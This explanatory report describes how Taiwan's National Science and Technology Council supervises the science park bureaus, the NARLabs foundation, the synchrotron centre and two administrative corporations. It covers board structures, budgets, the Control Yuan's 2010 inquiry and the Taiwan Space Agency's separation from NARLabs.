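| Subordinate agency | Hsinchu, Central Taiwan and Southern Taiwan science park bureaus | Directly, as the superior agency |
| Foundation set up by statute | National Applied Research Laboratories (NARLabs); National Synchrotron Radiation Research Center | Through funding, evaluation and the board |
| Administrative corporation (行政法人) | National Science and Technology Center for Disaster Reduction; Taiwan Space Agency | By nominating the board and grading results each year |

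A foundation is legally a private body, even when the state pays for it. Under the Foundations Act of 2018, a foundation is set up when someone endows it with property for the public benefit, the responsible authority gives permission, and a court registers it. It counts as government-endowed if public bodies supplied more than half of its fund. An administrative corporation is a public body with its own board and budget, and its staff are not civil servants.

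### The science park bureaus

The NSTC controls the three park bureaus most firmly, because they are its subordinate agencies and it can give them orders. Each bureau has its own organization act. The Ministry of Justice lists 33 laws and regulations in English under the NSTC, and 17 of them deal with the parks or the bureaus.

These rules cover companies' investment plans, management fees, goods held under customs bond, sewage and industrial waste. Others provide for expropriating factories with compensation and for compulsorily auctioning private ones. The parks therefore need much local administration as well as a landlord. The bureaus have an operating fund with its own rules on income and spending.

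### Why the laboratories share one foundation

The government formed NARLabs in 2003 by combining seven national laboratories into a nonprofit institute, according to *Science and Technology*, a page on the government's Taiwan website. In March 2025 the institute changed its English name to the National Institutes of Applied Research (NIAR) but kept its Chinese name, 國家實驗研究院.

The first article of the National Applied Research Laboratories' founding act gives the foundation's purpose as making good use of shared experimental facilities, supporting advanced research and training scientists. The Control Yuan quoted the article in a 2010 inquiry into how the NSC supervised the foundation. Sharing expensive equipment was meant to keep the state from paying for the same thing twice, and putting the laboratories under a single foundation was meant to help them work together.

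The centres did little joint work at first. Projects involving more than one centre took only about 5 per cent of the 2010 budget. The Control Yuan blamed the centres' separate interests and weak coordination by the NSC. It pointed in particular to two laboratories with complementary work. One helped universities design chips and have them made, and the other could make experimental devices that commercial chip plants would not accept. Their joint projects came to 4.3 per cent of their combined budgets over four years.

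The two merged in 2019 as the Taiwan Semiconductor Research Institute, according to the Inserm-NARLabs conference page *The organizers > NIAR*. The merger went further than the closer cooperation the Control Yuan had asked for, but it took nine years.

Wang (2019), in *Chances and Challenges of R&D Management in 21st Century*, a presentation by the foundation's president, listed eight centres:

- laboratory animals
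- earthquake engineering
- space
- ocean research
- high-performance computing
- semiconductors
- science policy and information
- scientific instruments

The space centre has since left. The National Center for AI Robotics opened under NARLabs on 10 April 2026, the Taipei Times reported.

In 2019 NARLabs had 1,389 employees and finances of US$273 million. About 43 per cent of the staff were researchers, and 40 per cent were engineers or technicians. The space centre had about 200 people when it left NARLabs, so about 1,200 would have remained if the other centres had stayed the same size.

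### Services for universities and industry

The foundation's main services are training researchers and students to use its equipment themselves, doing engineering work that universities and companies order, and giving government agencies technical help. In 2010 the chip design centre was handling about 2,200 designs a year for universities. NARLabs also takes visiting researchers, and for 2026 it invited applications from full-time academics of associate professor rank or above, according to STUST's *Application for the "First Round of Visiting Researchers for 2026"* (2025).

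Some of NARLabs' newer work is aimed at industry. In January 2026, it introduced an open research platform for packaging chips without a substrate, the usual supporting layer, according to Focus Taiwan's *National research center unveils substrate-less chip-level packaging technique* (2026).

The laboratories' computing centre supplies computing power for AI. TIPLO's *To advance sovereign AI, NIAR partners with NVIDIA, AMD* (2025) describes how the centre started the Taiwan Computing Power Alliance in May 2025 to bring together suppliers and users, with Nvidia and AMD among the partners. The centre's supercomputer also supports chip research, and NCHC's *Nano 5* (2025) reports on an event on that subject.

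Most of the services were free when the Control Yuan looked into them. NARLabs valued its 2009 services at NT$1.45 billion and charged NT$251 million. The synchrotron centre, which produces intense beams of X-rays and other light for studying materials, valued its services at NT$518 million and charged about NT$16,000. The Control Yuan wanted both foundations to set reasonable fees, so that users would not waste the facilities and the value of the work would be easier to see.

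The synchrotron centre replied that it followed international practice by charging nothing to researchers who published their results and NT$35,000 per eight-hour session to companies that kept theirs secret. Its NT$518 million figure is the company price multiplied by the 14,800 sessions used in 2009, but many academic users could not have paid that price. Their research money also came mostly from the NSC and other public bodies, so higher fees would largely have moved public money from one account to another.

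### Who controls NARLabs

The premier appoints all 11 to 17 directors of NARLabs for renewable three-year terms, under Article 7 of its act, and three to five supervisors under Article 8. One of the supervisors, the standing supervisor, must attend board meetings. The foundation's charter requires the full board to meet at least every six months, and a smaller group of executive directors is supposed to meet every two or three months. The synchrotron centre has a similar structure, with 9 to 15 directors and three supervisors.

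The NSTC has a more direct link to NARLabs through the chair of the NARLabs board. The science minister chaired the board in 2019, and Wu Cheng-wen, the head of the NSTC, chaired it in January 2026. This makes it easier for the council to pass on its priorities to the foundation. It also means the person responsible for supervising the foundation helps run it.

Even so, the NSTC cannot change the foundation's charter by instruction alone. Taipei District Court's *臺灣臺北地方法院民事裁定113年度法字第158號* (2025) approved a set of amendments on 31 March 2025, after the board had voted for them. Wu applied to the court as the foundation's chair, and the papers included a letter from the NSTC.

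Legislators influence NARLabs through its budget. The Office of the President's *財團法人國家實驗研究院及國家同步輻射研究中心98年度預算案審查報告（修正本）* (2009) records that they cut NT$57.7 million from its planned spending of NT$6.49 billion for 2009. Most of the cut matched a reduction in the NSC's own budget, but they also cut staff costs, travel and utilities. They asked NARLabs to publish how many people each project employed, because otherwise a few people could draw high pay and bonuses unnoticed.

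A year earlier, legislators had gone further and told the NSC to consider bringing NARLabs back into the civil service. Until the legislature approved the NSC's report on the matter, NARLabs had to raise at least 10 per cent of its funding itself. Legislators complained of procurement scandals and improper hiring, and said the NSC led the review of the foundation's budget but could not control the foundation itself.

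NARLabs raised 13 per cent of its total income itself in 2009, but almost two-thirds of that came from government contracts and services, so only about 5 per cent of the total came from outside the government. The Control Yuan suggested paying staff bonuses out of private income to encourage them to raise more of it. The NSC had reservations about bonuses because most of the money NARLabs raised itself was public.

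The 2022 restructuring did not change this arrangement. The official table of transferred powers lists six articles of the NARLabs act and six of the synchrotron centre's act, and for each the NSTC simply takes over MOST's responsibilities. The table lists 20 articles of the law on science parks, which reflects the council's much greater involvement with the parks. The act on the disaster reduction centre isn't listed by name, so MOST's powers over the centre passed to the NSTC under the table's final, general entry.

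### The 2010 inquiry

The most detailed criticism of the council's supervision comes from the Control Yuan's 2010 inquiry. In January 2009 the premier, Liu Chao-shiuan, called for closing research institutions that had finished their work, performed badly or become a way of rewarding people with jobs. The NSC then had NARLabs assess whether each of its 11 centres should continue.

Each centre assessed itself, then reviewers chosen by NARLabs examined the self-assessment, and then the NSC held its own review. But some reviewers took part in more than one stage, and several were directors or supervisors of NARLabs. The NSC's chair and deputy chairs sat on the final panels, even though the NSC was supposed to use the results to decide which centres to close. The Control Yuan objected that they were all both player and referee, a criticism that MOST's last minister later made of the ministry.

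The reviewers told seven centres to fix their problems within a year and undergo another assessment. Several needed to define their purpose. The Control Yuan thought this delayed decisions about closing or merging them. It also found that the second assessment, in 2010, again used directors as reviewers, with the NSC's chair or a deputy presiding.

Of the seven centres, the one for typhoons and floods was no longer on the foundation's list by 2019, and another had become part of the semiconductor institute. The space centre left in 2023. The policy centre was still part of the foundation in 2019, though the Control Yuan had doubted that it could become a national think tank and had suggested turning it into an administrative corporation under the planned ministry.

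The inquiry also found that some directors rarely came to meetings. On the board that served from 2006 to 2009, eight of the 17 directors attended no more than half the meetings in person, and the premier reappointed two of the eight. Two directors never came. The executive directors once went ten months without meeting. The NSC had no rules for checking attendance, so it could not tell the premier which directors deserved another term.

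The Control Yuan proposed a formal correction (糾正) against the NSC over the assessments and the boards. It sent the NSC its other findings, on matters such as staffing, fees and the space centre, and asked for a reply within two months.

### How the space agency left NARLabs

The space centre began in 1991 as a government programme office and joined NARLabs in 2003. By 2010, its leaders had disagreed about how to run it, and satellite projects had ended before new ones were ready to replace them. A small satellite built with Russia for NT$75.9 million lasted only five months in orbit, and Taiwan's ground station could not communicate with it. The Control Yuan told the NSC to assess whether the country needed the centre for its long-term development.

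The government eventually decided to expand the centre and make it independent. On 19 April 2022 legislators passed a bill to separate the National Space Organization, as the centre was then called, from NARLabs. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Legislature clears bill to upgrade national space agency* (2022) reported that the Space Development Act required a legal entity to carry out national space plans. The organization said independence would help it develop technology, train people and support the space industry. It would also start screening applications to launch rockets from Taiwan.

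The Taiwan Space Agency began work under its new law on 1 January 2023. According to the Taipei Times (2023), it planned to more than double its staff by hiring about 300 people over three years, and its new legal status allowed it to offer higher pay.

The Taiwan Space Agency is an administrative corporation under its founding act, though Focus Taiwan described it as an agency directly affiliated with MOST. The act, promulgated on 4 May 2022, names the NSTC as the agency's supervisor, although the NSTC did not open for another 12 weeks.

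Separation removed NARLabs as an intermediate layer. The NSTC now nominates the space agency's 11 to 15 directors and its chair, and the premier appoints them. The chair nominates a full-time director to run the agency, subject to the board's approval. The act gives the NSTC several other powers:

- It approves the agency's development goals and long-term plans.
- It receives the annual plan and budget for its records after the board has passed them.
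- It inspects the agency's property and finances and evaluates its performance.
- It can cancel, change or suspend actions that break the law.
- It must approve any borrowing in advance, and the debt has to be able to pay for itself.

The agency therefore has more freedom over its yearly work than over its long-term direction. If more than half of the agency's income comes from the government, the NSTC must send the agency's budget to the legislature for review. The NSTC also sends the legislature an analysis of the agency's annual evaluation, and legislators can call in the heads of the NSTC and the agency to answer questions.

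Several of the rules deal with problems the Control Yuan had found at NARLabs. The space agency's board must meet every three months. Directors must attend in person, and anyone who misses three meetings in a row without good reason loses their seat. At least half of the agency's evaluators must be scholars, other experts or impartial members of the public, but the act doesn't expressly bar the agency's own directors or the head of the NSTC from taking part in the evaluation.

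Oversight of procurement is weaker. The agency is exempt from most of the Government Procurement Act, though the NSTC must approve the purchasing rules it uses instead. When legislators passed the bill, they also adopted non-binding resolutions asking for a fair and transparent process and for people with a conflict of interest to stand aside, which suggests they expected problems.

The disaster reduction centre had already left NARLabs in much the same way. It was one of the 11 centres assessed in 2009, and its founding act of January 2014 made it an administrative corporation under MOST. It has the same number of directors as the space agency, but officials may hold no more than a third of the seats, whereas at the space agency they must hold at least half. The government may want more control over the space agency's board because of the agency's role in state secrets and launch permits.

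The space agency's act also lets the NSTC dissolve the agency, with the cabinet's consent, if poor results or changed circumstances prevent it from fulfilling its purpose. The staff's contracts would end, any remaining property would go to the treasury, and the NSTC would take over the agency's debts.
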